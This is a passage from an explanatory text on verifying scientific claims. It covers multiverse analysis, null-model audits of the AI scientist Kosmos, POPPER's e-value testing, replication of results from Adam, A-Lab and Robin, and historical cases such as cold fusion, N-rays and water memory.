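For Paper A, all 216 specifications gave a positive effect, which strongly supports the direction of the finding. But 58% of results were significant with the published definition of the outcome, and only 2% with an alternative definition. Gao and Xiao call a choice like this the decisive fork. Anyone who relies on the paper's statistically significant result needs a good reason to prefer the published definition.

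Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole areas but calculated uncertainty at a finer level. Suppose a policy covers ten regions with a thousand shops each. Shops in the same region share its economy and weather, so the data are closer to ten independent observations than to ten thousand. Recalculating uncertainty at the level of whole areas raised the paper's p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150.

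Paper E compared places that received a treatment at different times, and some of its comparison places had already received it. When the agents removed those comparisons, most specifications gave effects in the opposite direction.

Paper J shows why the percentage of significant specifications isn't enough on its own. Nearly half of its specifications, 91 in all, were significant, but 90 of them also showed an effect before the treatment. The percentage of specifications that stay significant isn't the probability that a claim is true. The specifications all use the same data, so they can all have the same flaw, and a low percentage may only mean that the dataset is small.

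The result also depends on which forks the agents propose. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with another company's model, the overall verdict matched the original for six of the ten papers. For one of the others, 46% of specifications survived, compared with 10% originally, because the second model never proposed controlling for a pre-treatment trend. A fixed list of forks can also miss choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analytic choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the categories they had prepared.

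It therefore makes sense to ask several models and at least one specialist for forks, without letting them see each other's answers. In a separate experiment, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data. Written reviews by other AIs left the agents' disagreement almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply in places, but largely because they copied the methods in those reports, so their agreement was not evidence that the methods were right.

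### Null models and the Kosmos audit

A null model shows what an analysis would find if the claimed relationship did not exist. The analyst scrambles or replaces the part of the data that matters for the claim, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and repeats the analysis many times. The scrambled embeddings in the wetlands study were a null model of this kind.

An ordinary p-value also compares a result with chance, but it often assumes that the data have less structure than they do. For example, thousands of genes become more active together when cells divide quickly, so a random set of genes may predict how a cancer develops even if none of them has a special role in it.

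In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used null models to test three claims the AI scientist Kosmos had made about radiation biology. They reconstructed each analysis from public data, then repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes.

| Kosmos's claim | Null model | Result for Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
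| The activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells activate the p53 stress response | 10,000 random sets of five genes | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| The genes *OGT* and *CDO1* each predict how strongly a group of other genes reacts to radiation | 10,000 random single genes | Correlations of 0.23 (*OGT*) and 0.70 (*CDO1*) across 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34.1% (*OGT*) and 0.39% (*CDO1*) | *CDO1* well supported, *OGT* not |
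| The activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 5,000 random sets of 12 genes | Put pairs of patients in the right order 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance | 1.7% | Plausible but uncertain |

The prostate result shows why the null model was useful. By a standard test, higher scores on Kosmos's 12 genes were significantly associated with a higher risk of recurrence (p = 0.007). But 37% of the random gene sets had an association at least as large. Kosmos's genes did rank patients better than most random sets, so Nusrat and Nusrat left the question open.

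The audit shows that Kosmos had no good evidence for the DNA-repair claim, but the claim could still be true, so calling it "false" is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. Chance alone would therefore produce a perfect correlation about 8% of the time, so four cell lines could hardly have supported the claim at the usual 5% level.

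The verdict on *CDO1* may be too generous. A share of 0.39% means 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well. That would be impressive if someone had chosen *CDO1* before looking at the data, but Kosmos proposed it after analysing the same dataset. If Kosmos searched through thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it was almost certain to find one like this. A stricter null model would involve scrambling the data many times, repeating the entire search each time, and recording how well the best gene did. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and treated genes as interchangeable. *CDO1* is a good candidate for a new experiment, but calling it a discovery seems premature.

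Three claims are also too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. Its developers published a broader test in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). They took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check them by doing their own analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

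| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The sample included only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Still, Kosmos did worst on interpretations, and a claim that overturns a consensus is usually an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that each of its discoveries comes with about 25 claims. At an overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of those would be wrong, and a reader needs to know whether the discovery depends on them.

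### Combining tests with POPPER

A broad hypothesis often has consequences in several datasets, and testing each consequence once may be more informative than analysing a single dataset many times. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tries to refute hypotheses in this way.

POPPER receives a hypothesis such as "the gene *ZAP70* regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. One agent proposes a test for a measurable effect that should be absent if the hypothesis is false. It sees each dataset's column names and descriptions but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on the result. A language model then discards tests that aren't relevant enough. A second agent writes and runs the code for each remaining test and reports a p-value. POPPER repeats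 this until the combined evidence is strong enough or it reaches a limit on the number of tests.

To combine the results, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. A large e-value is therefore evidence of a real effect.

The likelihood ratio from the earlier example is an e-value. It was 16 for a positive result. A negative result has a 20% chance if the claim is true and a 95% chance if it is false, so its ratio is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. If the claim is false, the average ratio is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1. Multiplying the ratios for one positive and one negative result gives only about 3.4. Because failed tests count against the claim, an agent gains nothing on average by running 20 tests unless it hides the failures.

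POPPER usually doesn't know how likely its tests are to detect a real effect, so it uses a general formula instead:

*e* = *κ* × *p*^(*κ* − 1),

where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With *κ* = 0.5, this is the same as 1 / (2√*p*). The table applies it to the *ZAP70* example.

| What POPPER tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
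| Whether *ZAP70* and genes in that pathway are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Whether genetic variants that change *ZAP70* activity also affect the pathway | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Whether rare variants of *ZAP70* go with immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues list no p-value for the third test, but their published total of 30.78 is possible only if that test counted as 0.5, the same as a complete failure.

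If the hypothesis is false, the running product is guaranteed to have a probability of at most *α* of ever reaching 1/*α*. Huang and colleagues set *α* to 0.1, so POPPER accepts a hypothesis once the product reaches 10. The same limit applies to gamblers who each start with $1 and bet everything on one fair game after another. On average they still have $1, so no more than one in ten can ever reach $10. This guarantee holds even if the agent decides after each result whether to continue, which would make ordinary p-values misleading.

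Sequential testing with e-values depends on three conditions. Each test must look for something that would be absent if the hypothesis were false. Each e-value must be valid given all the information the system already has. The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far. The second condition is hard to meet with public datasets, because a language model may have been trained on papers about the same data and could propose a test that is likely to succeed given what those papers reported.

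To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of the datasets, which removed any real relationships.

| Set of hypotheses | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings from six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes that affect interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes that affect interferon-gamma, another immune signal | 8.5% | 59.1% |

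These error rates are close to or below the intended 10%. But shuffling the data also destroys any patterns the model might remember from training, so this test can't show whether the model relied on memory. Removing the relevance check raised the error rate for interleukin-2 to 34%, and using a weaker language model raised it to 78%, so the mathematics alone does little to prevent errors from irrelevant or badly run tests. Nine computational biologists who tried 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks did about as well as POPPER and took nearly ten times as long, but 18 tasks are too few to detect a modest difference in performance.

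Huang and colleagues also describe a false positive. POPPER was testing whether the gene *RAB39A* regulates interleukin-2. In the third round, the first agent sensibly proposed checking whether genetic variants near *RAB39A* affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. But the second agent checked only whether variants affect the activity of *RAB39A* in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2. The p-value was tiny, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The calculation did not test whether *RAB39A* regulates interleukin-2, so the first condition failed and the guarantee no longer applied.

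This kind of mistake seems typical. Among 128 failed runs, the most common fault was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), and only one run involved invented information. Someone checking POPPER's verdict should start with the test that has the largest e-value, read its code, and ask whether a positive result would be surprising if the hypothesis were false.

Even when the guarantee holds, the starting probability matters. With the rates for interleukin-2, a true hypothesis is about seven times as likely as a false one to be accepted, so acceptance would raise a claim's probability from 1% to only about 7%.

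### Confounding and bad measurements

All these methods take the dataset as given, including any measurement errors. Gao and Xiao point out that their method can't recover unrecorded decisions about how people collected the data, or show that a measure captures what it is supposed to.

Confounding is just as hard to remove. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, such as an illness that keeps people indoors and makes them depressed. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. *Vitamin D as a Lifespan Neuroimmune Signal in Psychiatry* notes that depression can reduce time in the sun, physical activity and diet quality, all of which may lower vitamin D. If that explained the whole association, Agent A's result could hold up in every specification, outperform every null model and produce a very large e-value, but vitamin D pills would still do nothing for depression.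 Adjusting for time outdoors helps only if the survey measured it well.

A trial can separate these explanations because chance decides who takes the vitamin. The VITAL-DEP trial assigned 18,353 adults aged 50 or over to vitamin D or a placebo and followed them for a median of 5.3 years. Depression or significant depressive symptoms occurred in 609 people who took vitamin D and 625 who took the placebo. *Effects of vitamin D supplementation on depression in adult women* reports a risk ratio of 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.09. It also reports that three trials limited to people with low vitamin D found a benefit, so vitamin D may still help them. But VITAL-DEP found no sign of a worthwhile benefit for older adults in general, which reanalysing NHANES could not have established.

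## Repeating the experiment independently

VITAL-DEP could answer a question that NHANES could not because its researchers collected new data. Replication also means collecting new data, but to test a claim that somebody has already made. It is the best check available for most claims about the physical world, although some replications are far more informative than others.

### What makes a replication informative

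If a chemist measures something twice with the same sensor, the second measurement helps rule out a chance fluctuation, but not a faulty sensor. Other people with their own instruments and supplies are less likely to share the fault. Repeating an AI scientist's experiment should also involve independently written analysis software, because a second copy of the same model may well write the same bug.

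The replicators should decide in advance what they will measure and what will count as success, preferably with the original team's agreement. SCORE's success rate varied widely with the criterion, so someone who picks the criterion after seeing the results can largely determine whether the replication counts as a success.

Statistical power matters most when a replication fails. The table assumes a 5% false-positive rate and a 50% chance, before the replication, that the claim is true.

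| Chance of detecting a real effect | Probability that the claim is true after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |
| 20% | 80% | 46% |

If a replication has only 20% power, its failure should hardly change anyone's confidence in the original finding. Replicators can easily end up with power that low by accident. To detect a correlation of 0.25 four times out of five, they need about 120 people. If the real correlation is only 0.10, a study of that size will detect it about one time in five, and they would need about 780 people to detect it four times out of five. The median correlation in SCORE fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so it is wise to plan for an effect well below the reported one.

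Repeating an experiment as exactly as possible tests whether the observation recurs. Testing the same idea with a different method is a better check on the interpretation. Repeating the laboratory test of the *yciO* enzyme, for example, would probably have shown the same weak activity. The evidence against the predicted function came from a different experiment, on bacteria that lacked *TsaC*. But when a different method fails to support the finding, the method itself may be unsuitable, so it helps to repeat the original experiment as well.

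### Adam's yeast genes

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's group built at Aberystwyth University, shows how the two approaches work together. Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, whose reactions seem to take place in yeast but whose genes nobody had identified. It found genes for similar enzymes in other organisms and searched yeast for genes with similar sequences.

To test a candidate gene, Adam grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without a nutrient related to the missing reaction. If the hypothesis was right, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. Adam grew each combination 24 times on a plate, arranged so that a well's position would not bias the result.

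In 2009, King's group reported 20 such hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Adam had taken more than 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth. A formal, machine-readable log linked these measurements to the hypotheses through over 10,000 units of research, so, as Ding and colleagues point out, anyone could trace a claim back to its evidence.

But growth is only indirect evidence of what an enzyme does, so King's group purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to the same enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. They mixed each protein with the enzyme's raw materials and measured whether the reaction took place. It did with all three, but not with a control protein. This test was not fully independent, because the same group ran it, but it didn't rely on Adam's growth measurements.

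The *Supporting Online Material* published with the results also describes a search of earlier literature. Together, the checks covered fewer than half of the hypotheses:

| Result of the later checks | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Protein test agreed, with no strong earlier evidence | 2 |
| Protein test agreed, and the literature already had strong evidence | 1 |
| Literature already had strong evidence, no protein test | 5 |
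| Probably wrong | 1 |
| Neither check settled it | 11 |

Adam had treated some known enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The right answers for its six hypotheses about these enzymes were already known, so the hypotheses served as positive controls rather than discoveries. Adam's growth experiments gave a statistically significant result for five of the six, which suggests a power of very roughly 80%, although six cases are too few to establish it precisely.

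The probable mistake concerned the gene *BCY1*, which Adam proposed as the gene for the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 nutrients it tried affected the altered yeast differently from normal yeast, and a difference this clear would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But *BCY1* helps to control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast didn't include this kind of control. Repeating the growth experiment would presumably give the same result. A test of the purified protein could show whether it is glutaminase.

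### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. In November 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). A later correction changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

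A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at angles that depend on the spacing. Software proposes which compounds could have produced the peaks, then adjusts a model of their structures until the pattern calculated from the model matches the measured one, a step called Rietveld refinement. If the target seems to make up more than half of the powder, A-Lab records a success and stops looking for a better recipe.

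Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after publication. He then worked through the results with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They found at least one of these problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes:

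| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model was an obviously poor match for the measured pattern | 18 |
| The structure in the final fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known compound with a random arrangement existed | 24 |
| A-Lab identified the compound correctly, but others had already reported it | 3 |

The third problem concerns A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄, a crystal in which magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regular positions. Chemists already knew a version in which the two metals are mixed at random. The regular version should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but A-Lab's measurement had none. The measured spacing of 4.203 ångströms also fits a random mixture, because it lies between 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. Simple interpolation between those values gives about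 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe.

Diffraction cannot distinguish some predicted compounds from known ones. In one case, the two patterns are almost identical because tin and antimony scatter X-rays very similarly. The predicted compound was one of five related to Naples yellow, a pigment that ancient Egyptians already used in several variants.

Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed data recovered from published plots and did not make any of the powders again. They acknowledged that recovering the data this way lowered its quality and that others might improve on their fits. The reanalysis was still enough to show that the published evidence didn't support the claim of novelty.

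Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable aim for an engineering demonstration, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is in the powder.

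*Nature* later published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. After refining the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 and called four inconclusive, so the result became 36 of 57. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

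The two sides may disagree less than it appears from their numbers. The corrected paper counts a version of a target with a partly random arrangement of atoms as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues did not consider such a version new if chemists already knew it. By the correction's broader definition, A-Lab probably made many of the compounds on its list, but the evidence doesn't show that it discovered any.

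Repeating the experiment faster would not have exposed the problem, because a second A-Lab making the same powders and using the same software would have misidentified them in the same way. A-Lab also stops after a success, which makes false successes more likely. It tried 353 recipes, or about six per target. If the software wrongly reported success for 5% of failed recipes, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false success in six independent failures. Before relying on such a system, its developers should test it on known compounds, known mixtures and randomly arranged versions of those compounds, and count its mistakes. For a claim of a new material, they should also use a second technique, such as measuring its chemical composition.

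### Robin's drug for an eye disease

In May 2025, FutureHouse announced that its AI system Robin had found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows and digests waste from the light-sensing cells. Robin searched the literature and proposed existing drugs that might make this layer swallow more waste.

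In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe two rounds of tests. FutureHouse's scientists treated a laboratory line of human retinal cells with compounds Robin suggested, and Robin analysed the data. In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 worked. In the second, the best of ten drugs was ripasudil, a related compound that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The main difference the preprint describes is that the person also subtracted background light, but it adds that there was very little background light to subtract. BestHub's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop* reports an increase of about 1.89-fold for the later *Nature* version. If that is right,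 the published effect is much closer to the human estimate than to Robin's.

The comparison between the two drugs was not quite fair either, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. The team also gave the cells fluorescent beads to swallow instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested, because the beads were easier to get.

Before the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, the team added a test on primary human cells, which come more directly from donors than a long-established cell line does, and found a second promising drug, KL001. The preprint's abstract had said that Robin identified "a novel treatment". The *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) quotes, describes what the team tested more accurately, saying that Robin confirmed efficacy "in vitro", meaning in cells outside the body.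 Nature Asia (2026) reports that the team says the treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), which FutureHouse updated when the *Nature* paper appeared, mentions no repeat by an outside laboratory, and none seems to have appeared since. Other researchers had already found that Y-27632 helps such cells to swallow more. This gives the general idea some independent support and makes the result in cells fairly believable, but also less surprising. Nobody has tested whether ripasudil helps patients.

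An outside laboratory could repeat the cell experiment quite easily, and chemical suppliers sell ripasudil. The cells need to form a complete layer and then grow for another week, after which the drug takes one hour to act and the beads take three. A good replication would compare several doses of both drugs, use the fragments that Robin suggested, and hide from the analyst which cells received which drug.

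### How bacteria came to explain ulcers

One of the best-known claims against a medical consensus took about ten years to move from laboratory evidence to patients. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid and stress, and many thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Australia, found curved bacteria in samples from ulcer patients. In a study of 100 patients they published in 1984, all 13 people with an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, had the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

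Other laboratories soon found the same bacteria, but it was harder to test whether the bacteria caused ulcers. Many people carried them without having an ulcer, and the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. This was useful evidence that the bacteria could cause inflammation, though it came from only one person, who knew what he had swallowed.

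Treatment trials provided the missing evidence. If the bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back. In 1988 Marshall's group, which had made the original claim, published a trial that compared patients by whether treatment had cleared the bacteria. Duodenal ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer had them. In 1993 an Austrian team reported a trial that randomly assigned patients to antibiotics or a placebo. Ulcers came back in 8% of patients who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took the placebo. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria.

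The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that specialists quickly took up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and reached agreement about as fast as the evidence allowed. He was disputing the common story that experts refused to listen. His account seems mostly right for researchers, who had to find drug combinations that reliably killed the bacteria and then follow patients for a year to see whether their ulcers returned. It was reasonable to doubt the idea in 1984, but that doubt was hard to defend after 1993.

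Medical practice was slower to change, even though the evidence was sufficient by 1995. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that only about 5% of ulcer patients were receiving antibiotics that year.

### The rise and collapse of cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Physicists believed useful fusion required temperatures of millions of degrees.

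They also objected that ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat. Anyone standing next to such an experiment for an hour would probably have received a fatal dose.

Early replications nevertheless seemed to succeed. On April 10, researchers at Texas A&M University reported extra heat, and a group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector had reacted to heat. The Texas group later found an electrical fault in its measurements. On May 1, Nathan Lewis of Caltech told a meeting of physicists that his team had found no sign of fusion. He also pointed out that unstirred liquid could be warmer in one part than another, which could look like extra heat. In November, a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive.

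Positive reports had an advantage at first because a laboratory could announce a success as soon as it measured one, while a laboratory that saw nothing had to continue for weeks and check its equipment before it could conclude much. Some false successes were also likely. If 60 laboratories had tried, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about three would have reported success even if the effect did not exist.

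Replications with better controls weakened the evidence for cold fusion, whereas for *Helicobacter* they had strengthened it. Some researchers still report extra heat. A team funded by Google looked for cold fusion for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of it.

### Whether a failed replication shows a lack of skill

Supporters of cold fusion could explain each failed replication by saying that the palladium electrode was the wrong kind or that the experiment had not run long enough. Such explanations can be legitimate, because some experiments need unusual skill.

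In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, the sociologist Harry Collins called the underlying difficulty the experimenter's regress. He had studied the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether their detectors were good enough, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, but only a good detector could show that.

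Calibration is one way to resolve this problem. Weber's critics applied small electrical pulses of known strength to their bars and checked that the detectors registered them. Collins objected that this assumes a pulse is similar enough to a gravitational wave, which Weber himself doubted. The objection is fair and applies to any calibration, but the philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had several other good reasons to reject Weber's claim. For example, Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and one in Rochester, New York, when the two sets of recordings were four hours apart, so his method could evidently find signals that were not there.

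A positive control tests the whole experiment, including the people running it. In 2010, a few members of the LIGO collaboration, which was searching for gravitational waves, secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper before learning that it was a test. LIGO made its first real detection in 2015.

A failed replication is stronger evidence against a claim when the laboratory has shown that it can detect known effects of similar size. As the earlier table shows, if a laboratory detects such an effect nine times out of ten, its failure to find the new one lowers the claim's probability from 50% to about 10%. If the laboratory is untested and its real chance of success might be only 30%, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 42%.

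Positive controls are harder to find when the claimed effect is completely new. An electric heater of known power can show whether a cold-fusion laboratory could measure extra heat, but not whether it prepared the palladium correctly. The original team could supply the materials or repeat the experiment under observation, as investigators arranged for water memory. The team should also list the conditions for success before anyone starts. If it adds a new condition after every failure, no failure can count against the claim.

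The same approach works when an AI scientist carries out the replication. Someone can hide a few known effects among the experiments, along with some samples that contain nothing. If the AI scientist misses the known effects, its failure to find the new effect is not a reason to doubt that effect.

### What replication costs

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The delays and costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

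| Field | What a replication involves | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the method on new data, with independently written code | Hours to weeks | Tens to thousands of dollars, or far more for a large AI model |
| Chemistry | Making the substance again and identifying it by more than one technique | Days to months | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
| Animals | Treating new animals, with blinded measurement | Months to years | Tens of thousands or more |
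| Patients | A new trial | Years | Often millions |

Practical problems can matter as much as the experiment itself. The cancer-biology project planned 193 replications and completed 50. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to repeat it without asking the authors. A complete log from an AI scientist could supply much of the missing detail. In clinical research, most of the delay comes from waiting for patients' outcomes. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the main trials behind newly approved drugs cost a median of $19 million.

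Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the robotic laboratory A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and that the company Ginkgo Bioworks runs experiments for scientists who submit them online. An outsider could use such a service to repeat an AI scientist's experiment without owning a laboratory. If the AI scientist used the same service, the outsider should repeat the experiment somewhere else.

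It usually makes sense to start with the cheapest replication that could show the claim to be wrong. Suppose an AI scientist proposes 20 drugs after its own cell tests, but only one result is real. Testing all 20 in animals at $100,000 each would cost $2 million. If an outside laboratory first repeats each cell test for $5,000, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 1.75 drugs will remain for animal testing. The total cost would average $275,000, but there would be a one-in-five chance of dropping the drug that works.

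## Adversarial review by people and by other AIs

An adversarial reviewer assumes the claim is wrong and looks for the quickest way to show it, while an ordinary peer reviewer decides whether a paper deserves publication. The difference matters because nobody has time to check everything. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

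An adversarial reviewer's job is to find faults, so they will find some even in a sound paper, and a long list of objections looks damaging whether or not any of them matters. Each objection is itself a claim that needs to be tested.

### The missing prism

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after his city, Nancy. The rays supposedly made a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen slightly brighter. Dozens of other researchers, mostly French, soon reported seeing this effect, but several well-known physicists in Britain and Germany could not see it.

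Robert Wood, an American physicist who had also seen nothing, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. He asked the observers to call out whenever he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes in brightness while his hand was still. Blondlot then showed him how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and read out the positions of its lines in the dark. Wood secretly removed the prism, and the readings stayed the same. In another test, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dimly lit clock easier to see. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, which supposedly gave off no N-rays, and the reported effect was the same.

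Each test took minutes and required no theory of N-rays. Wood changed the supposed cause without telling the observer and checked whether the observation changed. Langmuir's test at Columbia and the scrambled embeddings in the wetlands study worked the same way. The successful replications had not exposed the error because the people who ran them also knew what they were supposed to see.

The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore objected in 1993 that the story rests on Wood's own account of his secret tricks, which is a fair complaint about the method. But a French journal also proposed an open test, in which Blondlot would say which of several sealed boxes contained a source of N-rays. He declined in 1906 because he considered the phenomena too delicate. His refusal is arguably stronger evidence against N-rays than the missing prism, since nobody could have accused the journal of trickery.

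### A week in Benveniste's laboratory

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues about an antibody that makes certain white blood cells release their contents. They reported that the antibody still worked after dilution to one part in 10¹²⁰. A litre of water has only about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so none of the antibody could have been left. Newspapers concluded from this that water had a memory.

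*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, had agreed to publish on the condition that he could send investigators. In July he went himself, with James Randi, a magician, and Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct. They watched Benveniste's staff do the experiment seven times. High dilutions seemed to work in the first four, in which the blinding was incomplete or absent. For the last three, the investigators coded the tubes, sealed the code in an envelope and taped it to the ceiling. The effect at high dilutions disappeared, although the antibody still worked at ordinary concentrations.

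They also went through the laboratory's notebooks and found that repeated counts of the same sample agreed too well. If a sample contains 80 cells on average, chance alone should make repeated counts vary by about nine in either direction. A person who knows the first count can easily nudge the second towards it without intending to cheat. The paper had also not disclosed that Benveniste's contract with a maker of homeopathic remedies paid the salaries of two co-authors.

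Benveniste compared the visit to a witch-hunt. He complained that none of the three visitors worked in his field, that they had put his staff under great pressure, and that they had set a few days' results against years of work. The first complaint isn't very strong, because his own staff prepared the cells and counted them. The pressure could have made them count badly, but then their counts at ordinary concentrations should have been worse too. Three blinded experiments are not many, but in 1993 a group in London published a larger blinded replication attempt that also found no effect.

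The way the investigators ran the inspection is harder to defend. Maddox published the paper, inspected the laboratory, wrote the verdict and decided how much space Benveniste got to reply. He could have sent the investigators before publication. The two sides also never agreed in writing what result would settle the matter, so Benveniste could reject the conditions afterwards.

### Opponents who agree on the test

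In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, write down what each side predicts, and often appoint a neutral person to run the study or settle disputes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularise the idea.

One of Daniel Kahneman's own disputes shows how adversarial collaboration can work. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter, and in 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. The older survey's questions could barely distinguish between degrees of happiness, so its results mostly reflected that group. Neither side could easily have found this by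 criticising the other's paper.

Researchers have also used the method to test claims that nearly all scientists reject. Marilyn Schlitz believed that people can sense when someone is staring at them, and Richard Wiseman did not. In the 1990s they ran the same experiment in the same laboratory, each using a camera to stare at their own participants in another room. The participants' skin seemed to react to Schlitz's stares but not to Wiseman's, and the same thing happened in a second study. A third joint study, published in 2006, found no effect for either of them. The first two results ruled out differences in equipment and procedure as explanations for the disagreement, but they didn't settle whether people can sense stares.

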